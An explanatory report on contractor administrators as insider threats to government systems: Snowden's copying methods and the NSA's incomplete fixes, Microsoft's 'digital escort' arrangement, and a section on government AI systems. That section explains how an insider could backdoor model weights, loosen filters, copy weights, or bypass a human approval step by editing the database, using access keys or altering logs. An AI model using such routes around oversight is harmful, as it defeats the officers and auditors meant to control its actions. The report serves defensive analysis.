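# Contractor administrators as insider threats to government systems, including government AI

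## What is administrator access, and why do contractors have it?

A contractor administrator works for a private company and installs, configures and repairs a government's computer systems. "Contractor" can mean the company, including any subcontractor or staffing firm in the chain, or a person that one of them employs. These administrators have powers that ordinary users lack, often including the power to read, change or copy a system's data. Edward Snowden, who copied National Security Agency files while a contractor, is the best-known American example of what can go wrong. In another case, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade let engineers in China help maintain clouds for the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The engineers worked through "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered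 the engineers' commands. Governments now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which run on servers that need administrators too.

### What an administrator can do

In a payroll office, a clerk uses a payroll program to look up employees and enter their weekly hours. The program limits which records the clerk can see or change. The system's administrator can create a new clerk account, install a different version of the program, or open the database that holds the records without using the program.

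The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such a person a privileged user, or "superuser". NIST's *privileged user* glossary entry describes someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security-related functions that ordinary users may not. Privileged access means the extra technical permissions attached to the administrator's account. CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Functions*, a web page that reproduces a NIST security standard, gives examples: setting up accounts, checking the system for tampering, installing patches, changing settings and managing encryption keys. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Privileged user accounts* definition adds the ability to modify event logs. This ability is important because it lets administrators alter the record of their own actions, unless a copy is kept where they can't change it.

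Repair work requires administrator access because faults occur in places that ordinary users cannot reach. To find out why a server keeps crashing, a technician has to read its internal logs, and may then have to replace a program file or change a security setting to fix it. Microsoft's engineers brought their escorts jobs such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix and reviewing logs, according to ProPublica. A firewall rule controls which outside computers may connect, and an update replaces code that the machine will then run. Anyone with permission to install a good update can also install a bad one. An organization can reduce the opportunity for misuse by granting permissions for one task and a few hours at a time, but it cannot list in advance every command that an unexpected fault will require.

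Maintenance access is privileged access for upkeep and repair, whether the engineer types the commands or someone else does. The Defense Department has recently taken a broad view of who has it. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post from a firm that helps cloud companies pass security reviews, quotes the department's June 2026 rules as treating all of a cloud provider's personnel with access to the systems as administrators. InfusionPoints says this could cover developers, analysts, outside vendors and on-call staff, but concedes that "access" still needs interpreting for each provider.

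### What counts as an insider threat

The official US definition of *insider threat*, in NIST's entry for the term, is the danger that an insider will use the access an organization has granted, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". The harm may be espionage, but it may also be terrorism, unauthorized disclosure, or the loss or degradation of government resources.

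Official definitions of "insider" differ. The federal regulation for companies that handle classified information, in *Acronyms and Definitions* on the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), covers only *cleared* contractor personnel with authorized access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them, and lists vendors and repair persons as examples. A foreign engineer with no clearance who dictates commands to an escort meets CISA's definition but not the regulation's.

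Malicious insiders do harm on purpose, motivated by money, a grievance or a cause. Some act alone, and others work with an outside criminal group or a foreign government, which CISA calls a collusive threat. Careless insiders cause harm unintentionally. CISA divides these cases into negligence, where a person knows a rule and ignores it, and accidents, where a person makes a mistake such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address.

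Coerced insiders act under someone else's pressure, perhaps a threat to a relative or a demand from a government with power over them. Impersonated insiders may have done nothing wrong, because an outsider has stolen their password or taken over their computer and now works under their name. CISA's page gives neither group its own category, but some security executives do. *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) collects comments from several, including Aviv Nahum of Above Security, who listed "compromised" and "coerced" insiders beside malicious and careless ones. These executives sell security products, so their views on the problem's urgency deserve some skepticism, but the distinctions are useful. CISA has moved a little in this direction. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the September 2026 revision of the agency's insider threat guide added material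 on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A background check may catch a person with large debts or foreign ties, but it does little about carelessness and nothing about a stolen password. Yet the server may receive the same commands from the same account in each case, so an investigator who has only the log may be unable to tell which kind of insider was involved.

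According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), companies with clearances must run an insider threat program, put a US citizen with a clearance in charge of it, and train every cleared employee before they first see classified information and every year afterwards. These requirements do not apply to companies that handle only unclassified data, even if that data is sensitive.

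### From the agency to the staffing firm

An agency signs a contract with a company, called the prime contractor. That company may pass part of the work to a subcontractor, which may pass part of it to another. Federal rules for classified work cover long chains of this kind, because the eCFR definitions count each subcontractor as a prime contractor in relation to its own subcontractors.

In Microsoft's work for the Defense Department, the escorts who entered commands on the department's systems could be employees of a subcontracted staffing company. ProPublica reported that around 2016 Microsoft engaged contacts at Lockheed Martin, whose IT business Leidos took over that year, to hire escorts. As its government business grew, Microsoft turned to more subcontractors, typically staffing companies. ProPublica identified at least two firms whose workers described themselves as escorts: Insight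 Global and ASM Research, a subsidiary of Accenture. It also obtained a copy of the security plan that Microsoft submitted to the department in 2025 and found no mention that escorts could come from staffing companies.

For decades, federal departments ran their own servers. In the 2000s, technology companies began renting out computing power and storage over the internet from very large data centers. Departments moved work to this "cloud" because federal officials expected it to bring more power, greater efficiency and lower costs. The companies' employees took over tasks that federal IT workers had done, and gained some control over who could reach the government's information.

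Agencies also rely on contractors for their expertise. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that only the people who work on the underlying cloud services would know how to fix them. An agency that buys such a service has no staff who know how it works internally, and could not easily hire any. Cost then influenced whom Microsoft used for the work. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who presented the escort idea to the government, said that hiring US citizens broadly to maintain the federal cloud would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. Crowley had a product to sell, and Microsoft did not answer ProPublica's questions about this account.

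How much control the provider gets depends on what the agency buys. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from DISA, the Defense Department's IT agency, describes the main arrangements. If an agency rents only infrastructure, the provider manages the physical machines and the software that divides each machine among customers, while the agency manages its own operating systems and applications. If it rents a platform, the provider manages more of the operating system. If it buys a finished application, the provider secures everything from the physical network up to the application, and the agency remains responsible for its data and any settings the provider lets it change. The agency may well hire another contractor to handle its share.

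### Clearances, FedRAMP and data levels

A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. It is not evidence of technical skill. Under the eCFR definitions, information is Secret if its disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Clearance holders must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and may see only the information they need for the job.

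The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has reviewed the security of commercial cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. Each company under review hires and pays an outside assessor to check its service. The central document has been the system security plan, in which the company describes how it protects a system and who may access it. Microsoft's 2025 plan was 125 pages long.

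This vocabulary is changing. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces the plan with a "Certification Package Overview" and a "Security Decision Record", renames authorization "certification", and replaces the Low, Moderate and High ratings with Classes A to D. One reason it gives is that too many people wrongly took a FedRAMP authorization to mean that the whole government had accepted a service's risk. The rules took effect in July 2026 and become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The Microsoft case took place under the older system.

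The Defense Department adds its own scale, the Impact Levels. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special controls, and Level 4 is for "controlled unclassified information", which law or policy restricts. Level 5 covers controlled information that needs more protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and anything higher follows separate rules. At Levels 4 to 6, the DISA guide allows some foreign personnel to use a system with official approval, but it requires administrators to be US citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", a term that includes permanent residents.

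### The parts of a government AI system

A chatbot or document-reading assistant in a government office looks like a single program. An administrator sees several parts, some of which may sit with different companies:

- The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, often many billions of them. They sit on disk as ordinary, very large files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.
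- The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, such as an order to answer only from the agency's own manuals. It is usually plain text.
- The serving software loads the weights into the memory of specialized chips, passes each request to the model and returns the answer.
- Filters check requests on the way in and answers on the way out, and block some of them.
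- Audit logs record who asked what and who changed which setting.
- Access keys are secret strings of characters that one program presents to another as proof of permission. One key may let an office's software use the model. Another may let the model's software search a database or send an order.

A contractor with privileged access could misuse such a system by altering it, copying it or operating it. Altering means changing any part of the system so that it behaves differently for the people who rely on it. The change might be a new sentence in the system prompt, a looser filter, or a backdoor in the weights, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Copying means duplicating the weights, or another protected part, to an unauthorized location. The original keeps working, so nothing appears to be missing. Operating means running the model for a purpose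 the agency has not approved, whether on the government's own machines, with a stolen access key, or on private hardware after copying.

Altering, copying and operating a model also require different access. Altering a part of it requires write permission. Copying requires only read permission and a way to carry a large file out. A working access key can be enough to operate the model. Security rules usually classify harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Copying fits the first category well, and altering fits the second. Unauthorized operation fits less well, because someone may use the model for their own task while the secrets stay where they were and every other user still gets correct answers.

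### Why an approval step may not bind an administrator

Many organizations guard against bad AI decisions by requiring named people to approve consequential commands before they run. How well this approval step works depends on where in the system it is placed.

Suppose a military supply office uses an AI system to propose fuel shipments. The application sends nothing to the depot until two named officers have clicked "approve". A subcontractor's employee administers the server that runs the application. This person has no account in the application, so they cannot click "approve".

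The application stores each proposal as a line in a database, with a field marked "pending". When both officers have clicked to approve, the application changes the field to "approved" and sends the order, using an access key kept on the same server. The administrator can change the field directly in the database, or install a copy of the application that lacks the check. More simply, the administrator can read the access key and send an order straight to the depot. The officers' screens would then show nothing odd, because the approval step never ran. If the audit log is also on that server, the administrator may be able to edit it.

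The application enforces the approval step only on its users, so an administrator who edits the database directly bypasses it. To constrain the administrator, a check has to depend on something outside their control. For example, if each officer signed the order with a secret key held on a personal identity card, and the depot's own computer verified both signatures, the administrator could not forge an approval by changing the database. The administrator could still alter what the officers see on the screen before they sign.

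When an agency rents a cloud server, the provider's staff administer the physical machine it runs on, so they pose the same problem. The DISA guide calls for encrypting stored data with keys that only the Defense Department controls. It says only that this increases the work an insider at the provider would have to do. Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but the machine must decrypt them to run the model. Unless special hardware shields the machine's memory, someone with deep enough access to the machine can then read the weights there.

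## How did Edward Snowden copy 1.5 million documents, and was the gap closed?

Edward Snowden began copying secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, while he was an administrator for the computer company Dell. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), his mass copying started on July 12, 2012, more than eight months before he joined the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton. People often assume that he copied the files as a Booz Allen administrator because he was working for that company when he flew to Hong Kong with them in May 2013.

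### The administrator job and the analyst job

Snowden had worked on intelligence contracts for Dell since 2009. In early 2012 he became a Dell administrator at the NSA's center in Hawaii, working under Dell's subcontract with CACI International. His job included moving large numbers of files between the servers NSA staff used to share documents.

In late March 2013, Snowden joined Booz Allen as an analyst, studying foreign networks and hackers for an NSA center that helped defend US military networks. The job gave him access to more documents, many of which he later took. His new desk lacked the kind of computer he had been using to take files out, so he went back after hours to his old desk at another NSA facility, a twenty-minute drive away, where his new job gave him no reason to be.

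The public still does not know whether the NSA withdrew his administrator's permissions when he changed jobs. The House committee established that he could still enter the old building and use the old computer, but its published text omits what his account could do by then. If he kept his privileged access, the NSA missed a routine step, and the remedy is to remove permissions on the day a person changes jobs. He may equally have lost that access and not needed it, since his analyst's account already opened the new documents and he lacked only a computer that would let him copy them and take them out. In that case, removing his permissions would not have stopped him, and the NSA would have needed tighter control over who could use the old computer.

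### How he collected the files

The House committee found that none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. He started with two common programs that download many web pages at once. The NSA allowed them on its classified networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them, such as downloading many files over a slow or unreliable connection. Much of the agency's internal information was on web pages. Snowden gave the programs lists of page addresses, and sometimes wrote a short script to generate the list. If a site numbered its pages in order, for example, the script only had to count upward.

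He then used his administrator's permissions to search other NSA employees' personal storage areas on the network, and copied what interested him. Some of these areas belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another NSA job, and he searched them for personnel files. He also found the entrance test for the agency's hacking unit, with the answers, among the documents he had taken. He passed the test and received an offer, but turned it down over the pay.

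Even as an administrator, Snowden could not open everything. According to the committee, he asked several co-workers for their security credentials and used them to reach information he could not otherwise see. One of the co-workers later lost a security clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues.

Snowden first saved the files in his own storage area on the NSA's network, so he still needed a way to move them onto something he could carry. At the time, NSA Hawaii was replacing its desktop computers with terminals, which have a screen and keyboard but leave the computing and storage to a central server. To save money during the change, the site let some staff use their old desktops as terminals. These machines still had their own processors and hard drives. Snowden requested one in late August 2012, and they were so common at the site that he needed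 no special approval.

Snowden knew that the NSA's network recorded everything users did on ordinary desktops while connected. The committee says the hybrid machines opened a loophole, but it has blacked out its explanation of how the loophole worked. From a hybrid machine, he transferred the files to removable media (devices such as USB drives and discs). The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, which later audited the NSA's repairs, dates the removals to between August 2012 and May 2013. This fits the committee's account, in which he was copying files inside the network from July and asked for the workstation in late August.

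### Why nothing raised an alarm

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off because his assigned work already involved transferring large amounts of data between servers. Such alerts compare an account's activity with what is normal, and heavy copying was normal for his account. He was authorized to move data in bulk within the network but not to collect it for removal, and both activities produce much the same traffic.

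At some point in 2012, another administrator noticed that Snowden's storage area held far more than most employees' and asked him what he was doing. Snowden described a task for the NSA's networks that was consistent with his duties, and the colleague accepted the answer. This was understandable because the explanation was plausible. To check it, the colleague would have had to open Snowden's files or ask a supervisor whether anyone had assigned the task, and few people do either because a co-worker is using a lot of disk space.

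Snowden's departure raised no immediate alarm either. On May 15, 2013, he told his Booz Allen supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical reasons. He flew to Hong Kong four days later. His leave ended on Friday, May 31, and the company started looking for him the following Monday. It reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published the first story based on his files. He had begun the mass copying almost eleven months earlier.

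The House committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced what Snowden took, or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of the download programs, disabled removable media on the computers of staff who did not need it for their work, and required a second person to take part in any transfer to removable media. The second-person requirement would also have covered employees who did need removable media. It would have depended on the second person checking what was being transferred rather than simply agreeing, as the colleague who asked about the storage had done.

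### An incomplete background check

Snowden first received a Top Secret clearance through a 2005 job as a security guard at a University of Maryland research center. He joined the CIA the next year as a computer technician. He got along poorly with his managers there, and one supervisor abroad recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior in about six months.

In early 2009, while still at the CIA, Snowden applied to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought later that year. The NSA found nothing against him in the clearance database that intelligence agencies share, and approved him in April. An adverse entry reached the database about three weeks after the NSA's check, but the alert function failed and the NSA did not learn of the entry at the time. In September 2010, Dell wanted to assign Snowden to support the CIA's computer systems, but the CIA saw the entry and refused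 to let him in. Dell put him on leave for three months and then gave him work that needed no clearance. About a year and a half after the CIA's refusal, he was an administrator at the NSA. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have treated him differently had it known about the entry. The alert function has since been repaired.

A periodic reinvestigation might have closed this gap. It came due in the fall of 2010, and the government gave it to another contractor, U.S. Information Services. The company's investigators finished in May 2011 and reported nothing derogatory. After the leaks, the government's counterintelligence office reviewed their work and called it "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to confirm Snowden's CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. They had not independently checked a past security violation he had reported himself. Their only character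 references were the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

The NSA would have learned from a better investigation that the CIA thought Snowden argued with his managers and went over their heads. That might have kept him out of an administrator's job. But the CIA's counseling memoranda contain nothing about leaking or objections to surveillance, and agencies employ many difficult technicians who never steal anything.

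### The patch that crashed the servers

Snowden's job let him change systems as well as read and copy files. In June 2012, a few weeks before the mass copying began, he installed a software patch on a group of servers in the NSA's classified networks to fix a security weakness. The patch crashed the servers instead, and several NSA sites lost access to the network.

The House committee describes the crash as a routine repair that went wrong, and nobody has suggested that Snowden caused it deliberately. The committee tells the story mainly because of the quarrel that followed, but it also gives some idea of how much an administrator in his position could alter. The servers supported field sites beyond Hawaii, so his action affected places where he did not work. After the crash, a senior technical manager e-mailed several administrators to ask who had installed the patch, and sarcastically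 criticized that person for not testing it first. It seems, then, that the patch was installed without a test that would have caught the fault, and that the manager did not yet know who was responsible.

The crash also drew attention to the patch. If an administrator had installed an update that weakened the servers' security but left them running normally, the sites would have kept their connections and the manager would have had no reason to send the e-mail. Someone would have had to inspect the software or compare it with an approved copy to find the change.

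### How reliable is the committee's account?

The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee ordered the review together in August 2014. Over two years, their staff requested hundreds of documents, attended dozens of briefings and visited Snowden's last two workplaces in Hawaii. They did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department had identified as a possible witness at his trial. They did not speak to his NSA co-workers and supervisors either, but interviewed officials who had read reports of interviews with them. Much of the testimony about his character and opinions is therefore third-hand. The public version of the review is also heavily redacted.

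The journalist Barton Gellman, who had received files from Snowden, published a rebuttal when the committee released its summary in September 2016. One disputed point is the summary's statement that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. A footnote in the full text notes that one of his associates claims to have seen official records showing that he received one in June 2004, but it also cites Snowden's 2006 online statement that he had no such diploma. The summary also says the mass downloads began two weeks after the quarrel over the patch. The e-mails date from June 21 to 25 and the copying began on July 12, so the "a few weeks" given in the body of the report is closer.

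These errors and disputes concern Snowden's life and character more than his methods. For the methods, the committee relied largely on the NSA's own reconstruction, especially an October 2014 paper on how he removed the documents. Only the agency had the technical evidence, but it also stood to gain from a story about a deceptive employee rather than lax controls. Even so, the committee's account reflects badly on the NSA. It describes download tools that anyone in the job could use, a workstation loophole the agency appears not to have known about, and alerts that did not go off. The account of the borrowed credentials needs the most caution, because Snowden disputes its description of his behavior and the committee's sources for it are an NSA briefing and an NSA memorandum.

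### What the 1.5 million figure counts

US intelligence agencies estimate that Snowden removed nearly 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, the NSA's internal one and a Top Secret network all the agencies share. The estimate leaves out 374,000 blank documents he downloaded from an Army message system. It does not show how many of the files he read or gave to journalists, or how many another government obtained. The committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything in the documents. He has disputed official totals of this size.

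By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the total, or fewer than 1,500 documents. The intelligence agencies sorted the rest partly by inference. One category holds unpublished documents that, judging from forensic analysis, Snowden "would have collected" while gathering the published ones.

The estimate of the damage also depends on which documents are counted. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million, on the cautious assumption that an adversary might have any of them. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset, and the committee complained that they had no plan to examine most of the others. The committee still judged that Snowden had done "tremendous damage" and that repairing it would eventually cost billions of dollars. The public cannot check this judgment because the supporting examples are blacked out.

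### Two views of his motives

Snowden says he acted to tell the public about surveillance he considered illegitimate. He has said his "breaking point" was the testimony James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, gave to Congress in March 2013. He also says he first raised concerns with more than ten officials, and that as a contractor he could not count on protection from retaliation. His supporters point out that the first story from the leak was about the NSA's collection of millions of Americans' phone records, and that Congress ended that program in its existing form in 2015.

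The House committee rejects nearly all of this. It presents him as a disgruntled employee who began copying files soon after a reprimand. In the argument over the patch, Snowden had replied to the manager's e-mail and copied in an executive several levels up. The NSA official in charge of the contract told him that his response was "totally UNACCEPTABLE" and that no contractor was to point fingers at a government manager, and Snowden apologized. The committee also notes that his mass copying began eight months before Clapper testified, and that it found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance with any official. It says most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programs of interest to foreign adversaries and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

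The dates suggest that Clapper's testimony did not cause the copying, although it could still have led Snowden to publish the files. But he had written to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012, also before the testimony. The evidence for the grievance theory is mostly timing, and people often quarrel with managers. One co-worker from an earlier posting remembered him saying, well before the quarrel, that the government had overreached on surveillance. Another, in Hawaii, remembered that he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. His download tools took whatever was on the pages, so the proportion of files that concerned privacy is weak evidence of which ones he meant to publish. Still, he took a great many secrets with no bearing on his stated cause, and exposed them to the risk of theft by carrying them abroad.

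The committee's legal case on whistleblowing is sound but incomplete. A 1998 law let intelligence contractors bring complaints to Congress, but it did not cover disclosing secrets to the press. The committee acknowledges that the law did not explicitly forbid reprisals against people who used it, but argues that a Defense Department regulation would have protected Snowden.

### The Secure the Net program

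In June 2013 the NSA began a program of security fixes called Secure the Net. It grew to 40 measures meant to tighten control of computers and data and increase oversight of staff. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, but that month the NSA told Congress it had completed 34.

Congress asked for an independent check, and the Defense Department inspector general produced *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report remained secret until June 2017, when a redacted version came out under a public records request, as Government Executive (2017) reported. The auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, choosing ones that dealt with privileged access and that they considered the highest risk. They visited four sites: NSA headquarters, its Texas center, its Utah data center and a laboratory at North Carolina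 State University. They did not pick the measures or the sites at random, so their results don't show how the other 33 measures were going.

| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new system for administrators' permissions | Effective | The NSA created three levels of access, matched to assigned tasks |
| Count the administrators | Effective | The NSA identified them and took privileged access from users who did not need it |
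| Put data centers and machine rooms under two-person control | Partial | Three of the four sites had unlocked server racks, and the NSA had no guidance on managing keys |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk users could still log in without it |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective | The software did not oversee all of their activity |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
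| Reduce the number of data transfer agents, who may use removable media to move data | Not effective | The number rose |

The auditors had trouble assessing the two reductions because the NSA did not know its starting numbers. Before the program, officials had kept the list of privileged users by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013 the agency removed privileged access from a group of users and made them justify getting it back. This gave it a reliable count of that group for the first time. The auditors thought the NSA should then have begun cutting from that number. Instead, it reported the exercise itself as a reduction, and the number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards. The auditors repeatedly asked for before-and-after figures but never received them.

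The same thing happened with data transfer agents. The NSA's list of agents had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In January 2014 the agency told everyone who wanted the authority to transfer data to apply for it. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents, and declared the measure complete. The number of agents then grew for the next twelve months. An NSA official told the auditors that the aim had been to vet every agent, not to reduce their number. Vetting has some value, and the agency may well have needed more people to move data. But each added agent is another person who can carry files out of the building, as Snowden did.

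The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The NSA had not decided in advance what would count as finishing a measure, so it could report one as complete when it was only partly done. The agency's deputy chief information officer told them that the NSA had been more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks. Its formal risk assessment was not ready until April 2016, nearly three years into the program. NSA managers asked the auditors to soften this part of the report, arguing that they had acted with urgency after a serious breach and that no organization can eliminate insider threats. The auditors agreed with both points but did not change the text.

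### Would the repairs have stopped him?

Of the seven measures in the audit, monitoring software most directly addresses the problem Snowden exposed, because it could have shown someone what he was doing with his permissions. The auditors found it ineffective. Two-stage login would have made a colleague's credentials harder to use, since the password alone would no longer have been enough. It would not have stopped him from using his own account, through which he did most of the copying.

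Two-person control of data centers prevents an administrator from being alone with the servers, where that person might remove a drive or connect a device, but Snowden worked from a desk. The House committee thought a separate measure, two-person control over transfers to removable media, would have stopped him. That measure was also one of the 40, but it was not among the seven that the auditors tested, and no public audit shows how well it works. Congress separately directed the NSA to adopt a two-person rule for its highest-level administrators.

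The committee found that in July 2014 the NSA had still not finished many of the measures on the list, including some simple ones, and that four remained unfinished in August 2016. That month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor who had earlier worked at the NSA, for taking classified material home.

### Later audits

No public audit shows that the NSA closed the gap, though there is evidence that it narrowed it. A follow-up audit, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), covers Secure the Net and a second program, Secure the Enterprise, which the agency started in 2015. Nearly all of the findings are blacked out, but the recommendations are more readable, and some are surprisingly basic. The auditors told the NSA to identify every device on its networks, to find all the smaller networks walled off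 inside the main one, and to work out how to monitor users on the desktop computers it did not yet cover. They also told it to check whether the measures it had reported as complete were good enough to meet their goals. When they published the report in December 2017, the auditors considered none of the recommendations fully carried out.

The NSA's reply is largely legible and unusually frank. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, accepted that the agency had lacked a comprehensive strategy, had been unable to carry out its plans in full and had weak internal controls. One reason the agency gave was that, until August 2016, its chief information officer had set policy for all of its computer systems but directly managed only some of them, while other departments ran the rest. The agency had since put all the systems under one office.

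In its reply, the NSA also said it aimed to ensure that no administrator could act "without being observed" or cover their tracks. This is much more demanding than cutting the number of administrators, and it addresses the weakness that Snowden used. As a step toward this, the NSA began sending weekly notices in September 2017 about devices that its monitoring did not cover, with instructions for fixing them. It expected to finish the whole program by mid-2018 and invited the auditors to come back and check. If they did, they have not published the result.

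In July 2018 the NSA's inspector general issued an unclassified version of a regular report to Congress for the first time. The report listed two-person control of data centers and equipment rooms among the significant recommendations still outstanding, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The earlier auditors had found this measure half-finished two years before. NSA managers had agreed with those auditors' recommendations, and in a statement that week NSA (2018) said they also agreed with all of the inspector general's and would work to carry them out.

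The most recent public result is in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). An outside accounting firm examined the agency's information security as a whole and made 13 findings. A federal agency's program must score at least 4 out of 5 to count as effective, and the NSA's fell short as of May 31, 2025. The firm explained that managers had not consistently applied and enforced security policies, which is close to what the auditors had said in 2016. However, the published summary does not mention administrators or Secure the Net, and the NSA could have fallen short for reasons unrelated to either. The NSA Office of the Inspector General also counted 258 open recommendations, one of them from March 2011, but it lists the older ones only by number, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concern privileged access.

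## How did Microsoft's digital escorts work, and what could they detect?

Engineers in China helped Microsoft maintain the Defense Department's clouds through "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands. Unlike Edward Snowden, who held a Top Secret clearance and worked inside National Security Agency buildings, the engineers had no US clearance and no direct access to the department's systems. The arrangement ran for nearly a decade before ProPublica revealed it in July 2025.

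The clouds held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the most sensitive information short of classified, and some of it directly supported military operations. By the government's definition, the loss or exposure of such data could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect on operations, assets and individuals.

### From the ticket to the pasted command

When one of Microsoft's cloud products needed technical support, an engineer in China filed a "ticket", an entry in an online job-tracking system, to take on the work. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met by video call on Microsoft Teams. The engineer might briefly describe the job, such as installing an update to fix a bug, before sending the commands. After limited inspection, the escort copied and pasted them into the federal cloud.

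Some commands are a single line that restarts a program or displays a setting. Others start a script, a file of commands that the computer carries out in order. In either case, the computer checks whether the account entering the command has permission. The escort's account did, so the escort could run the commands the engineer had chosen.

DISA, the Defense Department's IT agency, told ProPublica that foreign experts only "offer guidance and recommendations to authorized administrators who perform tasks". That describes the procedure correctly, but escorts controlled the decision only if they could judge the advice. An escort who couldn't tell what a command did had to either paste it anyway or refuse it and leave the fault unrepaired.

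Information also passed from the cloud to the engineer. To find a fault, an engineer needs to know about the system's error messages, logs and configuration. People involved in the work said that foreign engineers learned detailed information about the federal cloud even with an escort present. Such information is useful to an attacker. For example, anyone who knows that a server runs an old version of a program can look up that version's published weaknesses. David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of DISA, said any visibility into the department's network was a "huge risk".

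The best figures on the scale of the work come from an anonymous escort who worked for the staffing company Insight Global. The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft engineers and developers in China, including dozens of new tickets a week. Microsoft has not published a total, but it was probably higher, because Microsoft used at least one other firm to supply escorts and also had engineers in India and the European Union working on the department's clouds.

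### Who the escorts were

In January 2025, Insight Global advertised for an escort to bring engineers without clearances "into the secured environment" of the government. The job paid $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's podcast about the investigation. The main requirement was a Secret clearance from the Defense Department, while particular technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The reporters found more than 100 possible escorts on LinkedIn, most of whom had recently left the military. Veterans are easier to hire for such a job because they often already have a clearance.

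The anonymous escort said that people got these jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". The escort and colleagues had some technical background, but the escort said they were "flying blind" when they pasted in code. The repairs varied too much for them to learn easily on the job. Insight Global disputes this account, saying that a clearance is only "one piece of the puzzle" and that it assesses each candidate's technical skills at interview and trains new hires on Microsoft's security policies.

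The practice of escorting uncleared technicians predates cloud computing. NIST had recommended it for repairs on government premises, such as in a restricted office. Its guidelines required the escort to be cleared, authorized and "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts were reliably cleared and authorized, but not always technically qualified.

Escorting over Teams also required more technical skill. An escort in an office can do much of the job by watching where a visitor walks, which cabinets they open and which screens they read. An escort on a Teams call can see little of this, and has to understand the engineer's commands to detect a harmful one.

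A person who could reliably judge an engineer's commands could probably do much of the engineer's job and would expect similar pay, a cost Microsoft had wanted to avoid. Indy Crowley, who had discussed the foreign workforce with federal officials and brought the escort idea back to Microsoft, told ProPublica that the company was balancing cost against effort and expertise: "So you find what's good enough." A Lockheed Martin project manager on the first escort contract doubted from the start that people hired at the pay Microsoft had set would have the "right eyes" for the job.

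### What an escort could and could not catch

Matthew Erickson, the former Microsoft engineer, said escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information, by accident or on purpose. Escorts could do this reasonably well without being programmers, because it takes no programming skill to recognize a list of names and home addresses, or to object when an engineer asks to open a file of passwords. An escort who suspected something malicious could end the session and file an incident report, which would start an investigation.

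Erickson also wrote that if an engineer supplied a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". A script's author can give it any name, so to check what it does, an escort would have to open the file and understand each command, along with any other programs the script starts.

For example, the script might restart three failed programs, as the ticket requested, but also create a new administrator account. The extra line would look much like the others, and creating accounts is a normal maintenance task. The servers would start working again, which would seem to confirm the script was harmless.

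Other jobs are harder still to check. A software update often arrives in a form people can't read, so an escort can confirm where the file came from but not what it will do. A new firewall rule may be one short line that allows traffic from a range of internet addresses, but the escort can't tell whether it is safe without knowing who controls those addresses.

The anonymous escort worried about an update that would let an outsider into the network. "Will that get caught? Absolutely," the escort said, but added that they had "no idea" whether anyone would catch it before it did damage. So even a critic inside the program expected Microsoft's other controls to catch such an update eventually. Erickson similarly said that an escort could not prevent bad acts but provided "a recording and a witness". The recording is valuable to an investigator, but the escort is less useful as a witness if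 they can report only that they pasted in what the engineer sent.

Another administrator at the NSA noticed that Snowden's storage area was unusually full and asked about it, but accepted a plausible answer. Most escorts would have struggled even to notice that something looked odd.

### Microsoft's defense

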